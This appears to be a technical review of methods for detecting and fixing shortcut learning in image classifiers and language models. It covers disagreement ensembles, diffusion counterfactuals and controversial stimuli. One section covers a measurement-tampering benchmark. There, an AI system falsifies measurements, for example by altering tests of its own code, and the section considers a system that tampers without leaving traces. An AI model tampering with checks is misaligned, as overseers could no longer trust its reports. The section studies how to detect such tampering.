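In the original Waterbirds dataset, about 5% of the training images show a bird on the wrong background. Both heads train on the bird labels, so a head that classifies the background gets these images wrong, and the loss pushes it towards classifying the bird instead.

The table gives test accuracy, with the spread between runs for the worst group:

| | Birds, average | Background, average | Birds, worst group |
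|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 84.7% | 63.1% | 51.1% ± 10.2 |
| D-BAT | 60.2% | 68.7% | 33.1% ± 23.4 |
| DivDis | 91.0% | 72.9% | 67.7% ± 8.1 |
| ACE, minimum 0.1 | 88.9% | 74.0% | 53.9% ± 12.8 |
| ACE, minimum 0.5 | 92.8% | 90.7% | 70.9% ± 2.3 |

Daniels and colleagues used the test labels to decide which head counted as the bird classifier and which as the background classifier. Someone using the method would need a few labels to make this choice, so the scores measure what the heads had learned but don't account for this extra labeling.

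This table doesn't establish that ACE trains a better bird classifier than DivDis. ACE leads by 3.2 points in the worst group, which is less than the variation between DivDis runs, and Daniels and colleagues call the two methods comparable. Lee and colleagues reported a higher figure for DivDis on this dataset, 81.0%, without using group annotations for tuning. Daniels and colleagues reused settings they had tuned on Waterbirds-CC, which may partly explain why their DivDis figure is lower.

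The difference is much clearer on backgrounds, where ACE's second head classified 90.7% of images correctly, compared with 72.9% for DivDis. The DivDis heads differed enough for one to classify birds well, but the other classified backgrounds poorly. Only ACE produced a model usable for sorting the images by terrain. The accuracy of the background classifier also matters for finding ambiguous inputs, because if that head relies on a mixture of features, its disagreements with the bird classifier may have nothing to do with the background.

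ACE's result depended heavily on the minimum set for the share of target images that conflict. Half of the images did, so a minimum of 0.1 was correct but far too low, and it gave a worst-group accuracy only 2.8 points above that of ordinary training.

In a second version of the test, one head received the bird labels and the other received the background labels. ACE with a minimum of 0.5 rose to 75.6% accuracy in the worst group and 94.8% on backgrounds. DivDis rose to 92.4% on backgrounds, close to ACE, but stayed at 66.9% in the worst group. D-BAT's average accuracy on birds rose from 60.2% to 89.6%, probably because its first classifier had learned the background cleanly and gave the second a better rule to contradict.

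### Detecting falsified measurements

Daniels and colleagues also applied ACE to language models, on a problem where the two features are whether a task succeeded and whether the measurements indicate that it did. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) provides test data for this problem. Measurement tampering is when an AI system manipulates several measurements to make a result look good when it isn't. For instance, a program that writes code might alter the tests used to check that code.

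Each dataset has a trusted part and an untrusted part. The trusted examples are simple enough for people to rule out tampering, so the measurements always match the real outcome. The untrusted part includes real positives, where the outcome and every measurement are good, and fake positives, where every measurement is good but the outcome is not. The task is to tell the two apart without outcome labels for the untrusted part.

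Daniels and colleagues used two of the four datasets:

- In Diamond in a Vault, each example is a short Python program. A vault starts with a diamond in it, a "protector" and a "robber" each run some code, and three measurements report the vault's greatest shine, its greatest hardness and its text description. In one fake positive, the robber removes the diamond and leaves a rock that is just as hard, while the protector's code has fixed the other two readings in advance.
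- In Generated Stories, the language model GPT-4 wrote stories about an AI that must earn a set profit by a deadline. The measurements are GPT-4's predictions of what an auditor would find by checking the bank's website, phoning the bank and analysing the transactions. The real outcome is GPT-4's answer to whether the money is truly in the account.

In these datasets, the measurements can be good when the outcome is bad, but they are almost never bad when the outcome is good. ACE therefore used pseudo-labels only for the first kind of conflict. The head that predicts "no" where the two heads disagree tracks the real outcome, so nobody has to label an ambiguous input to choose it.

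The score is the probability that a random real positive ranks above a random fake one, so guessing scores 0.5. In the tests by Daniels and colleagues, the strongest method was a probe, a simple classifier applied to a language model's internal state, which scored 0.985 on the diamonds and 0.961 on the stories. Roger and colleagues train this probe to recognise untrusted examples in which the measurements contradict one another, reasoning that a contradiction is evidence of a failed attempt at tampering. ACE came within 0.01 of the probe on the diamonds. On the stories, it scored lower than the probe but much higher than two simpler baselines. DivDis scored between the baselines and ACE on both datasets, and was further behind ACE on the stories.

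The probe scored higher than the 0.95 and 0.86 that Roger and colleagues had reported for it. Daniels and colleagues suspect that small differences in how the underlying models were trained explain the gap, and they warn against comparing scores between the two papers.

The probe needs the measurements from the untrusted data, but ACE didn't use them. This could be an advantage against an AI system skilled enough never to fail at tampering, because such a system would leave no contradictory measurements for the probe to learn from. Daniels and colleagues have this case in mind, but the experiments didn't test it, because 15% of the examples in the untrusted diamond data have contradictory measurements. The benchmark's other two datasets contain no strong evidence of failed tampering and would have been closer to it, though one is so difficult that Roger and colleagues found no method that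 clearly beat the simple baselines.

The assumed minimum of 0.1 was also favourable, because about 10% of the untrusted examples were fake positives. Someone monitoring a real system would not know how often it falsified its results. If it rarely did, a minimum of 0.1 would force the heads to disagree about honest successes.

### Disagreement over irrelevant features

Even with an accurate minimum, the heads may disagree based on an unrelated feature if that doesn't hurt their accuracy on the labelled data. Daniels and colleagues name this as one of two fundamental limitations, along with the choice of the minimum.

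Suppose 12 of the 100 target photographs show snow, six with cows and six with camels, and no training photograph does. One head could classify every photograph by animal, and the other could do the same but reverse its answer whenever there is snow. The two would disagree on six photographs in each direction, enough to satisfy a minimum of 0.1, and both would fit every training label. Neither would have learned the background, so a person who labelled a disputed photograph would find out only how one head reacts to snow.

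This risk is present throughout the measurement data, because the untrusted examples are harder than the trusted ones as well as more likely to involve tampering. Two heads could learn to disagree about complicated programs whether or not the measurements had been tampered with. Daniels and colleagues suggest, but have not yet tested, combining ACE with domain adaptation methods that penalise a network for representing the labelled and target data differently, which would make it harder for a head to use snow or complexity as a signal.

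## Generating images that separate features which always occur together

DivDis, D-BAT and ACE all need target data in which the features conflict, but such inputs may not exist in any collection. If every cow in an archive stands on grass, an image generator could create a picture of a cow on sand, but a generator trained on the same archive has no example of one to learn from.

Researchers have tried two ways to get around this problem. One is to stop training the generator early, while it still mixes up the features. The other is to edit an existing image until a classifier's prediction changes, then ask a person whether the correct label has changed too.

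### Stopping an image generator early

A diffusion model learns to generate images by removing noise. During training, a program blends each image x with random noise ε:

z = √α · x + √(1 − α) · ε

At α = 0.64, for example, the blend is 0.8 times the image plus 0.6 times the noise. A network learns to estimate the original image from blends at every noise level. To generate a new image, the program starts from pure noise and applies the network many times, removing a little noise each time.

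*Mitigating Shortcut Learning with Diffusion Counterfactuals and Diverse Ensembles* (Scimeca, Rubinstein et al., 2025) presents DiffDiv, a method that trains a diffusion model on completely correlated images and stops before the model fits them too closely. If the training images showed only cows on grass and camels on sand, a model that matched them perfectly would generate only those pairings, but a partly trained one also generates others, such as cows on sand. DiffDiv then trains an ensemble of classifiers to agree on the real images and disagree on the generated ones.

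To see when new combinations appear, Scimeca and colleagues used simple coloured shapes with four features (colour, orientation, scale and shape), each with three possible values. They trained a nearly perfect classifier on all the combinations and used it to identify the features in images from different stages of the generator's training. They describe three phases:

- In the burn-in phase, many of the images count as new combinations, but they do not look like the training images.
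- In the originative phase, new combinations are less common, but the images look more like the training data. Examples include hearts in colours that hearts never had in training.
- In the exact phase, the generator reproduces the training data almost perfectly and generates few new combinations.

The high count in the burn-in phase probably means little. The four features have 81 possible combinations, and the training images contain only three of them. If the classifier assigned values at random to an unrecognisable image, the combination would be new 96% of the time.

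### Testing which feature a network uses

To find out whether the ensemble had learned different features, the researchers used the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test for Machine Learners (WCST-ML), which Scimeca, Oh and colleagues introduced in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (2021). It is named after a psychological test of how flexibly people switch between rules for sorting cards.

Suppose that in training every circle is red, every square is green and every triangle is blue, with the labels 1, 2 and 3. A blue circle then separates the two rules. A network that answers 3 is going by colour, and one that answers 1 is going by shape. With K features that each have L values, the test covers all L^K combinations and gives the network f one score per feature:

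acc_k(f) = (1 / L^K) × Σ Pr[ f answers with the value of feature k ]

where the sum runs over all the combinations. In the example there are nine. A network that uses only colour gets all nine right when colour determines the labels. When shape determines them, it gets three right, because the two features agree only in the training combinations. A perfect score on one feature therefore means a score of 1/L on every other.

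The networks in the 2021 experiments also strongly preferred some features over others. On the coloured shapes, three very different architectures all scored close to 100% on colour, although the other features predicted the labels equally well. When the researchers left colour out of the shapes, the networks relied on scale instead. On photographs of faces, the networks relied most on ethnicity, then gender, then age, and this order was the same across ten random starts.

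The test can only detect features that someone has listed. In the face experiments, the three listed features together did not fully explain the networks' accuracy on the correlated images, and Scimeca and colleagues suspected that the networks were also using a shortcut nobody had labelled.

### The DiffDiv experiments

DiffDiv's three datasets were the coloured shapes (ColorDSprites), UTKFace and CelebA. UTKFace contains face photographs annotated with age, gender and ethnicity. In each training set, all the listed features were completely correlated.

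| | Features | Training images | Combinations in training | Passes through the data before stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured shapes | Colour, orientation, scale, shape | 34,998 | 3 of 81 | 100 |
| UTKFace | Ethnicity, gender, age | 1,634 | 2 of 8 | 800 |
| CelebA | Pale skin, oval face | 2,914 | 2 of 4 | 1,200 |

For each dataset, the researchers used 3,000 unfiltered generated images to train ensembles of 100 ResNet-18 networks. The training loss was cross-entropy on the real images plus γ times a disagreement loss on the generated ones. They tried five disagreement losses. Two push each network's predictions away from the ensemble's average, using absolute or squared distance. Two others push pairs of networks apart, using cross-entropy or KL divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. The fifth is the independence loss from DivDis.

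For comparison, they trained some ensembles without a disagreement loss and others to disagree on real images in which the features were uncorrelated. They assigned each network to the feature whose test it scored highest on.

Without a disagreement loss, all 100 networks used the same feature, which was colour, ethnicity or pale skin depending on the dataset. The next table shows how many networks switched to another feature under the disagreement loss that caused the most switches. It also gives the ensemble's average accuracy on held-out images with the original correlation.

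| | Switched, generated images | Accuracy | Switched, real images | Accuracy | Accuracy without disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured shapes | 11% | 78.6% | 16% | 72.9% | 100% |
| UTKFace | 23% | 81.6% | 38% | 84.7% | 92.0% |
| CelebA | 9% | 65.0% | 14% | 72.4% | 85.7% |

(The paper's text gives 14% for real images of coloured shapes, but its table implies 16%.)

The loss of accuracy means that many networks became worse at the task, not only different from one another. Every listed feature predicts the label in the held-out images, so a network that successfully switched from colour to scale would still classify them correctly. On CelebA, the 65.0% accuracy is not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

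This also makes the number of switches harder to interpret. A network that guessed at random would score about the same on every feature's test, and the rule would still assign it to one feature. The ensembles' average accuracy on the neglected features rose under every loss, which is some evidence of real learning. But the gains were small, between 3% and 8% on the coloured shapes and no more than about 2% on CelebA.

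### Whether generated images are as good as real ones

Scimeca and colleagues claim that the generated images produce about as much diversity as real ones. They base this mainly on how much the networks' predictions vary, which was almost always within 5% of the figure for real images. But random errors also make predictions vary, so the number of networks that switch features is a better measure of whether the method works.

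Averaged over the five losses, 7.8% of networks switched with generated images of coloured shapes and 9.8% with real ones. On CelebA, the averages were 4.4% and 5.4%. These differences are small partly because neither kind of image worked well. On UTKFace, the gap was larger, with averages of 10.8% and 26.8%. Increasing the number of real UTKFace images to match the number of training images also raised the share of networks that switched under the independence loss from 6% to 24%.

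The paper also claims that DiffDiv is enough to remove dependence on shortcuts. But in every experiment, at least 77% of the networks still used the shortcut, so a majority vote would usually have followed it.

Listing the alternative features takes only one good network for each, so a few switches could be enough if they covered every feature. On the coloured shapes, most networks that switched moved to scale, and no loss moved more than 2% of the networks to orientation or to shape. On UTKFace, at most 1% moved to age. The harder features were therefore still mostly missing from the ensemble.

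DiffDiv also relied partly on the kind of data it is meant to replace. The researchers chose γ by training ensembles to disagree on real, uncorrelated images and looking for the best balance between accuracy and diversity. Someone without such images would have to choose γ another way.

### When to stop training the generator

The right stopping point varies widely between datasets. The originative phase lasted from about 10 to 100 passes through the data for the coloured shapes, from about 450 to 800 for UTKFace and from about 1,000 to 1,200 for CelebA. The classifier used to identify the phases on the coloured shapes was trained on images of every combination of features, and a user who had those images would not need a generator.

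Scimeca and colleagues suggest using the ensemble to choose the stage instead. The user saves the generator at several stages, trains an ensemble on images from each, and picks the stage that gives a large rise in diversity for a small loss of accuracy. On the coloured shapes, this gave roughly the same stage as the classifier had. Diversity was similar over a broad range of stages, so the choice does not have to be exact. However, this method requires training a new ensemble for every stage, and choosing by diversity alone could favour images that merely confuse the networks.

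### Whether a generator can separate features it has never seen apart

Diffusion models can combine familiar elements in new ways, but not reliably. *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, a 2023 study of diffusion models on synthetic shapes, points out that such models sometimes produce objects that do not exist but unpredictably fail at other combinations that seem no harder. The generators in that study also received a description of the concepts in each training image, whereas DiffDiv's generator receives only the images.

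Later work suggests that success depends on how many combinations of features the training data contains. *When Do Diffusion Models learn to Generate Multiple Objects?* (2026) argues that the earlier successes came from images of single objects whose properties varied continuously, so the training data covered the possible combinations densely. In its experiments, accuracy on unseen combinations fell as more were held out of training, and enlarging the training set helped only a little. *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?* (2026) also found that the number of distinct combinations in training matters more than the number of images.

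This is a problem when features are completely correlated, because coverage is then as low as it can be if every value of every feature must appear at least once. The coloured shapes cover only 3 of 81 combinations, and adding more red circles would not increase that number.

*Compositional World Knowledge leads to High Utility Synthetic data* (2025) considers a milder case, in which the training data includes every combination of gender and hair colour except blond women. Standard diffusion models trained on limited combinations learned the association between the features. The paper proposes a different training objective and reports that models trained with it generated the missing combinations faithfully, and that classifiers trained on these images were more robust.

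*Catastrophic Compositional Generation* (2026) reaches the more pessimistic conclusion that standard models which combine concepts only when generating an image fundamentally struggle to produce images outside the distributions they learned from. It suggests changing the architecture or the training, for example by using models that represent objects separately.

None of these results directly contradicts DiffDiv, which needs only some new combinations in a batch, not a particular one. But they give little reason to expect it to work on photographs with many correlated features. Whether a half-trained generator mixes two features depends on which errors it happens to make, and the user cannot choose which features it separates.

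### Editing an image until the classifier changes its answer

The second approach starts with a real image and a trained classifier. A program makes a small, realistic edit to the image that changes the classifier's answer, and the edited image is called a counterfactual explanation. If turning the grass under a cow into sand changes the answer from "cow" to "camel", the classifier was relying on the background.

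People must be able to recognise the change, which rules out the tiny alterations that Pagliardini and colleagues found when they searched near training images. A generator helps by restricting the search to images that look real.

Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Counterfactual Explanations*, were, as far as they knew, the first to use a diffusion model for this. Their method, DiME, works as follows:

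1. Add noise to the image, but only part of the way, so that its general layout survives. They used 60 of the 200 noise steps.
2. Remove the noise one step at a time. At each step, push the image towards the target answer while keeping it close to the original.
3. If the classifier's answer has not changed at the end, push harder and start again.

The push in step 2 reduces a weighted sum of two losses:

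λ_c L_class + λ_p L_perc

L_class is small when the classifier gives the target answer, and L_perc is small when the new image looks like the old one. The classifier was trained only on clean images and may misclassify noisy ones, so at every step DiME removes all the remaining noise to get a clean preview, computes how the preview should change, and applies that change to the noisy version. This is slow because 60 steps, each with a full preview, require roughly 1,800 runs of the network.

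DiME's edits of celebrity photographs looked much more realistic than those of earlier methods. Its edits to smiles scored 3.17 on a standard measure of the distance between generated and real images, where lower is better, compared with 29.4 for the best earlier method.

Jeanneret and colleagues also criticised the usual way of checking such edits, which was to train a second classifier, known as an oracle, to count how many facial attributes had changed. Attributes such as age and make-up are correlated in ordinary photographs, so the oracle may have learned shortcuts too.

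### Asking a teacher about the edits

An explanation does not repair the classifier. *Towards Fixing Clever-Hans Predictors with Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation* (2023) added that step. Its title refers to a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to other signals. Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, developed the method further. Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) has five steps:

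1. Train a classifier, the student, in the ordinary way.
2. For each image, generate an edited version that changes the student's answer.
3. Show both versions to a teacher, who decides whether the edit changed what the label describes.
4. If it did not, add the edited image to the training data with its original label.
5. Retrain the student and repeat.

In the cow example, the student classifies a cow on grass as "cow" and the edited picture of the same cow on sand as "camel". The teacher still labels the animal a cow, so the edit is a false counterfactual. The program adds the edited picture to the training data with the label "cow", which gives the dataset the example of a cow on sand that it lacked. If the edit had turned the cow into a camel, it would have been a true counterfactual, and the student's new answer would have been correct.

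CFKD uses disagreements between the student and the teacher, so it does not need a second classifier. The teacher only has to be able to recognize a cow. Nobody has to name the shortcut beforehand, though anyone who compares a few pairs will probably notice that the background keeps changing.

Ordinary validation images have the same correlation as the training images, so Bender and colleagues use feedback accuracy to decide when to stop. Feedback accuracy is the share of edits to validation images that the teacher accepts as true counterfactuals. If the teacher accepts 120 of 800 edits before retraining and 640 of 800 afterwards, feedback accuracy has risen from 15% to 80%, and the student's answer more often changes for the right reason.

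A generator trained only on images of cows on grass and camels on sand may turn the cow into a camel when it changes the grass to sand. The teacher would accept that edit, and the shortcut would stay hidden. Bender and colleagues identify this failure in some earlier editing methods, which swapped one common group for another. Their method, the Smooth Counterfactual Explorer, tries to change one feature at a time. When it makes several edits to the same image, it also blocks changes it has already used, so that each edit can reveal a different feature.

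### The 2026 reproducibility study

*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) compared CFKD with Group DRO, Deep Feature Reweighting, P-ClArC and RR-ClArC, four other ways of repairing a biased classifier. The last two find the direction in the network's internal representation that corresponds to the shortcut. P-ClArC then removes that direction, while RR-ClArC penalises the network for responding to it.

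They used five datasets. Four came in two versions with 1,000 images each for training and validation. In the symmetric version, the shortcut matched the label in 98% of images, which left only eight training images in each of the two rare groups. In the asymmetric version, only one group was rare. The shortcuts were:

- the brightness of the background behind a small square, when the label was the brightness of the square (Squares)
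- the opacity of a watermark, when the label was whether a person was smiling (Smiling)
- gender, when the label was blond hair (Blond)
- the colour cast of a hospital's images, when the label was the presence of cancer (Camelyon17)

The fifth dataset, Follicles, has a natural shortcut. It contains 1,507 microscope images of ovarian follicles, which researchers count to test whether chemicals harm the ovaries of rats. The label is the stage of growth, which depends on the layers of cells around the follicle. But growing follicles also tend to be larger, so a classifier can do fairly well using size alone.

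The table shows accuracy averaged over the four combinations of label and shortcut, and CFKD's accuracy on the combination where it was least accurate. The other methods had the correct shortcut labels.

| | Before repair | Best other method | CFKD | Worst group before | Worst group, CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1% | 79.6% | 94.5% | 1.8% | 88.3% |
| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1% | 92.4% | 91.5% | 12.0% | 78.0% |
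| Smiling, symmetric | 51.3% | 68.7% | 79.6% | 7.3% | 51.2% |
| Smiling, asymmetric | 59.4% | 80.5% | 86.6% | 1.0% | 84.4% |
| Blond, symmetric | 72.7% | 74.5% | 79.1% | 38.2% | 52.1% |
| Blond, asymmetric | 76.2% | 78.6% | 87.2% | 40.6% | 67.9% |
| Camelyon17, symmetric | 55.3% | 81.3% | 78.7% | 9.2% | 45.9% |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 75.4% | 81.8% | 75.4% | 42.1% | 36.2% |
| Follicles | 72.5% | 82.7% | 83.9% | 48.1% | 66.7% |

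CFKD had the highest average on six of the nine tests and came second on two. Its lead on Follicles is too small to mean much. The Follicles test set had about 150 images, perhaps a dozen of them in the smallest group, so one more mistake in that group would have lowered the average by about two points.

On the asymmetric Camelyon17 images, CFKD did not raise the average, and results for the worst group declined. Delzer and Bender could not find the cause. The edited images looked plausible to them, but without training in pathology they could not tell whether an edit had changed the signs of cancer or only the colour. A hospital's pathologists could presumably judge the edits, but the engineers repairing the classifier would need their help to diagnose any failure.

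The comparison probably favours CFKD because its teacher was an oracle, a classifier trained on a version of the data in which all the groups were the same size. Anyone with such data could use the oracle itself instead of repairing the student. The oracle stands in for a human expert, and the results show what CFKD can do with a teacher about as reliable as that classifier. Bender is also one of CFKD's inventors, so the study is not an independent check.

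The program made four edits of each training and validation image, or 4,000 for a dataset of 1,000. At five seconds each, a human teacher would need about five and a half hours to judge them, whereas DivDis needed 16 labels or fewer to choose between its heads. The extra work yields more in CFKD, because the judgments supply new training images as well as a choice between rules, but the time required would limit it to problems that justify hours of an expert's work.

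The study also does not test how well CFKD works when the features are completely correlated. Delzer and Bender report that the 2023 experiments succeeded even when the rare groups were empty, a case in which none of the other four methods can work. In their own tests, the rare groups were never empty, so both the student and the generator had at least a few examples in which the features occurred separately.

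## Controversial stimuli: images optimised to split two classifiers

CFKD's edits must look real, so it needs a generator that can change one feature without the other. A program can also create a disputed image without a generator or photographs, by starting from random noise and adjusting the pixels until two trained classifiers disagree. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2020) developed this method in *Controversial stimuli* to find out which neural networks best predict how people recognise images. It uses existing classifiers, whereas DivDis and ACE train new hypotheses.

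Ordinary test images may not reveal such conflicts. If owners photograph their pets with phones and professionals photograph wild animals with better cameras, a network could separate pets from wild animals by invisible traces of the camera and still give the same answers as people.

### From noise to a disputed image

Suppose that the program wants classifier A to recognise a 7 and classifier B to recognise a 3. Each classifier gives every digit its own probability. These probabilities need not add up to 1, because an image can contain two digits or none. The controversiality score of an image is

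c = min { p_A(7), 1 − p_A(3), p_B(3), 1 − p_B(7) }

If classifier A gives 7 a probability of 0.9 and 3 a probability of 0.1, the first two terms are both 0.9. If classifier B gives 3 a probability of 0.8 and 7 a probability of 0.3, the other two terms are 0.8 and 0.7. The score is the smallest of the four, 0.7, which is below the researchers' threshold of 0.75. If changing the image further lowered B's probability for 7 to 0.2, the score would rise to 0.8 and the image would pass.

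A score that used only p_A(7) and p_B(3) could be high even when the classifiers agree. For example, given an image with a clear 3 beside a clear 7, both classifiers might assign 0.9 to each digit. The shorter score would then be 0.9, while the full score would be 0.1.

For handwritten digits, the search works as follows:

1. Fill an image of 28 by 28 pixels with random shades of grey.
2. Estimate how a small change to each pixel would alter the score.
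3. Change the pixels in the direction that raises it, a procedure called gradient ascent.
4. Repeat until the score stops rising. If it is still below 0.85, start again from new noise, making up to five attempts.

The program maximises a smoothed version of the score, because an exact minimum depends on only one of its four terms at a time. The smoothed version depends on all four at first, then mostly on the lowest. With the probabilities above, B's answer for 7 would receive about 48% of the weight at the first setting and 99.5% at the second. In one example in the paper, the search took 373 steps.

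### What a disputed image proves

If classifier A detects a 7 but no 3, and classifier B detects a 3 but no 7, at least one of them must be wrong, whatever the image shows. The search may not find such an image, either because it gets stuck or because none exists, as when the two classifiers assign exactly the same images to each digit.

An adversarial example is an input designed to make a classifier give a wrong answer, usually a real image with changes too small for people to notice. Golan and colleagues describe it as a conflict between a classifier and the true label. Two classifiers that disagree about an image cannot both be right, so every controversial image is an adversarial example for at least one of them. An adversarial example that leads both to the same wrong answer is not controversial.

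The searches also differ in whether they need a true label. Someone who alters an image of a 3 until a classifier labels it 7 has to assume that it still shows a 3. That assumption is safe for tiny changes, but a large change might turn the image into a real 7, and the classifier would then be right. A search for controversial images needs no true label, because a person can judge the finished image.

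An older method, maximum differentiation competition, also creates images to compare two models. *Adaptive stimulus optimization for sensory systems neuroscience* describes how it raises or lowers one model's response as far as possible while holding the other's fixed, then swaps the models. For example, two formulas might both rate a compressed photograph 5 out of 10 for quality. The method could make one version that the first formula rates 9 and another that it rates 1, while the second formula still rates both 5. If people find one version much better, the second formula is wrong. *Derivatives and inverse of cascaded linear+nonlinear neural models* notes that this reduces the choice between two vision models to a single visual experiment, while the conventional approach fits thousands of measurements. Golan and colleagues extend the idea from single ratings to categories. They push the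 two models' responses in opposite directions within one image, and the search doesn't have to stay near a real photograph.

### Nine digit classifiers

The first experiment compared nine classifiers trained on MNIST. Five were discriminative networks, which learn only to assign labels, or variants of them with extra non-digit training images or a different internal structure. Two of these were adversarially trained, meaning they were trained on images altered to mislead them. Two generative classifiers modelled what images of each digit look like. Analysis by synthesis (ABS) had a separate network for each digit, and Gaussian KDE compared pixels directly with the training images.

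The remaining two classifiers used the same trained network, CapsuleNet, and differed only in how they chose a digit. One took the network's label directly. The other used the network to redraw the image as each digit and picked the digit whose drawing was closest to the original.

For each of the 36 pairs of classifiers, the researchers tried to create 90 images, one for every ordered pair of different digits. They kept 20 per pair of classifiers, 720 in all, and added 100 ordinary test images. Thirty people rated how likely each image was to contain each digit, on a five-point scale from 0% to 100%, and could give several digits a high rating, or none. Each classifier's score was the correlation between its probabilities and one person's ratings, averaged over the 30 people.

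| Classifier | Test error | Controversial images | Ordinary images | All images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small VGG | 0.47% | 0.434 | 0.919 | 0.516 |
| Small VGG, also trained on non-digits | 0.59% | 0.498 | 0.918 | 0.592 |
| Predictive coding network | 0.42% | 0.490 | 0.921 | 0.567 |
| CapsuleNet, direct label | 0.24% | 0.439 | 0.921 | 0.541 |
| CapsuleNet, redrawing | 0.29% | 0.566 | 0.912 | 0.643 |
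| Adversarially trained, limit on each pixel | 1.47% | 0.459 | 0.890 | 0.538 |
| Adversarially trained, limit on total change | 1.07% | 0.565 | 0.887 | 0.623 |
| Gaussian KDE | 3.21% | 0.621 | 0.675 | 0.632 |
| ABS | 1.00% | 0.671 | 0.779 | 0.699 |

(The paper's text puts Gaussian KDE second overall, but its table puts the redrawing version of CapsuleNet slightly ahead.)

On ordinary images, most of the classifiers were almost impossible to tell apart. The controversial images separated them and nearly reversed their ranking, moving the two generative classifiers from the bottom to the top. CapsuleNet had the lowest test error, but one of the lowest correlations on controversial images. Redrawing raised CapsuleNet's correlation from 0.439 to 0.566 without retraining, so how a classifier uses what it has learned can matter as much as its training.

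Images optimised to make ABS and a discriminative network disagree almost always looked like the digit intended for ABS. This is probably because ABS gives a high probability only to images that resemble real examples of a digit, while faint patterns can change a discriminative network's answer. Having a separate network for each digit doesn't explain the advantage, because Golan and colleagues trained ten small VGG networks, one per digit, and the combination came no closer to human judgments.

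Even ABS fell short of the noise ceiling, the best score possible given that people disagree with one another. The average ratings of the other 29 people predicted each person's answers significantly better than any classifier did.

### Seven photograph classifiers

The second experiment used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of ten kinds of animal and vehicle. The seven classifiers formed 21 pairs, which gave 420 controversial images, and the researchers added 60 ordinary ones. They ran the experiment twice, with new controversial images and 30 new people each time, and got almost identical results.

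| Classifier | Test error | Controversial images | Ordinary images | All images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, pretrained on ImageNet | 4.37% | 0.166 | 0.894 | 0.302 |
| Wide-ResNet | 6.22% | 0.162 | 0.795 | 0.268 |
| Predictive coding network | 6.66% | 0.208 | 0.812 | 0.274 |
| Adversarially trained, limit on each pixel | 12.97% | 0.340 | 0.696 | 0.387 |
| Adversarially trained, limit on total change | 18.38% | 0.337 | 0.622 | 0.373 |
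| Gaussian KDE | 61.21% | 0.080 | 0.133 | 0.114 |
| JEM-20 | 9.71% | 0.351 | 0.827 | 0.434 |

JEM-20 learns both to label images and to model what they look like. It has the same architecture as Wide-ResNet, yet its correlation on controversial images was more than twice as high, which supports the idea that modelling the images helps. But the two adversarially trained networks, which do not model images, did about as well. Gaussian KDE, one of the best digit classifiers, came last.

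About seven in every eight images were controversial, so the overall rankings mostly reflect how the classifiers handle those images. On ordinary photographs, VGG-16 was the closest to human judgments. Golan and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of image measure different things and that none of the classifiers works as people do.

### Images that mean nothing to people

When both classifiers are ordinary discriminative networks, the controversial image often looks like noise. For example, one network confidently classifies it as a 7 and the other as a 3, but people see neither digit. Adding non-digits to one network's training set did not prevent this, even though they made up four-fifths of its training images.

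The answer "neither" counts against both classifiers and gives no reason to prefer one. Suppose that A gives 0.9 to 7 and 0.1 to 3, B gives the reverse, and each classifier's two probabilities are independent:

| Person's answer | Probability according to A | Probability according to B | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 only | 0.81 | 0.01 | 81 to 1 for A |
| 3 only | 0.01 | 0.81 | 81 to 1 for B |
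| Neither | 0.09 | 0.09 | None either way |

This is a serious problem for anyone trying to discover which feature a label was meant to describe. If one network classified the cow photographs by animal and another by background, a search from noise would probably produce a pattern with no recognisable animal or scenery. A person could not label that pattern, but they could label a photograph of a cow on sand, and their label would show which feature was meant.

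In the Zuckerman Institute's 2026 interview *Why are Scientists Looking to Provoke Disagreement Among AI Models*, Kriegeskorte accepts that both models can be wrong about an image. He says such an image reveals a weakness in both and shows that researchers need a new model, though some models are still "less wrong" than others. The experiments support this to some extent, because the researchers scored every classifier on every image. An image made to split two networks can therefore favour a third that correctly detects no digit. This is useful for comparing theories of vision, but it doesn't help someone who must choose between only two classifiers.

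The instructions in the CIFAR-10 experiment also make those ratings harder to interpret. In pilot runs, a minority of people rated every category at zero for all the unnatural images. The researchers then told participants that every image contained hints of at least one category, and asked them to give a rating of at least 25% to anything an image brought to mind. They also offered a bonus for detecting objects that were hard to recognise. Some ratings may therefore be guesses about images in which people would otherwise have reported seeing nothing.

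Starting from a real digit instead of noise makes the resulting image more recognisable, and ABS kept its advantage when the researchers tried this. But they advise against it because any visible digit may be left over from the starting image and unrelated to either classifier. Tiny changes to a real image may also make two networks disagree without altering any recognisable feature, as Pagliardini and colleagues found.

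### Sentences that split language models

Language models estimate how likely a sentence is, so two of them can disagree about which of two sentences is more likely. *Testing the limits of natural language models for predicting human language judgments* (Golan, Siegelman and colleagues, 2022) used such disagreements to compare nine models, ranging from ones based on counts of two-word sequences to GPT-2, BERT and other neural networks. The study showed pairs of sentences to 100 English speakers, who chose the sentence in each pair that they would be more likely to encounter.

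This design avoids "neither" answers. When the models prefer different sentences and a person must choose one, the choice agrees with exactly one model. That choice may still be weak evidence if both sentences are strange, so participants also rated their confidence.

For random pairs of Reddit sentences, the models mostly gave the higher probability to the same sentence, and they did not differ significantly in how accurately they predicted people's choices. The researchers then searched the Reddit sentences for pairs on which two models disagreed. GPT-2, for example, gave a higher probability to "Where is Vernon Roche when you need him" than to "Rust is generally caused by salt and sand". ELECTRA ranked them the other way, as did all ten people who saw the pair. Across all such pairs, though, GPT-2 predicted people's choices better than every other model except RoBERTa.

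The researchers also created new sentences by replacing words in real ones, one at a time. A program lowered the sentence's probability under one model while keeping it at least as high as before under the other, then repeated the process with the models swapped. From "Luke has a ton of experience with winning", it produced "Nothing has a world of excitement and joys" and "Diddy has a wealth of experience with grappling". GPT-2 assigned a low probability to the first, and ELECTRA to the second.

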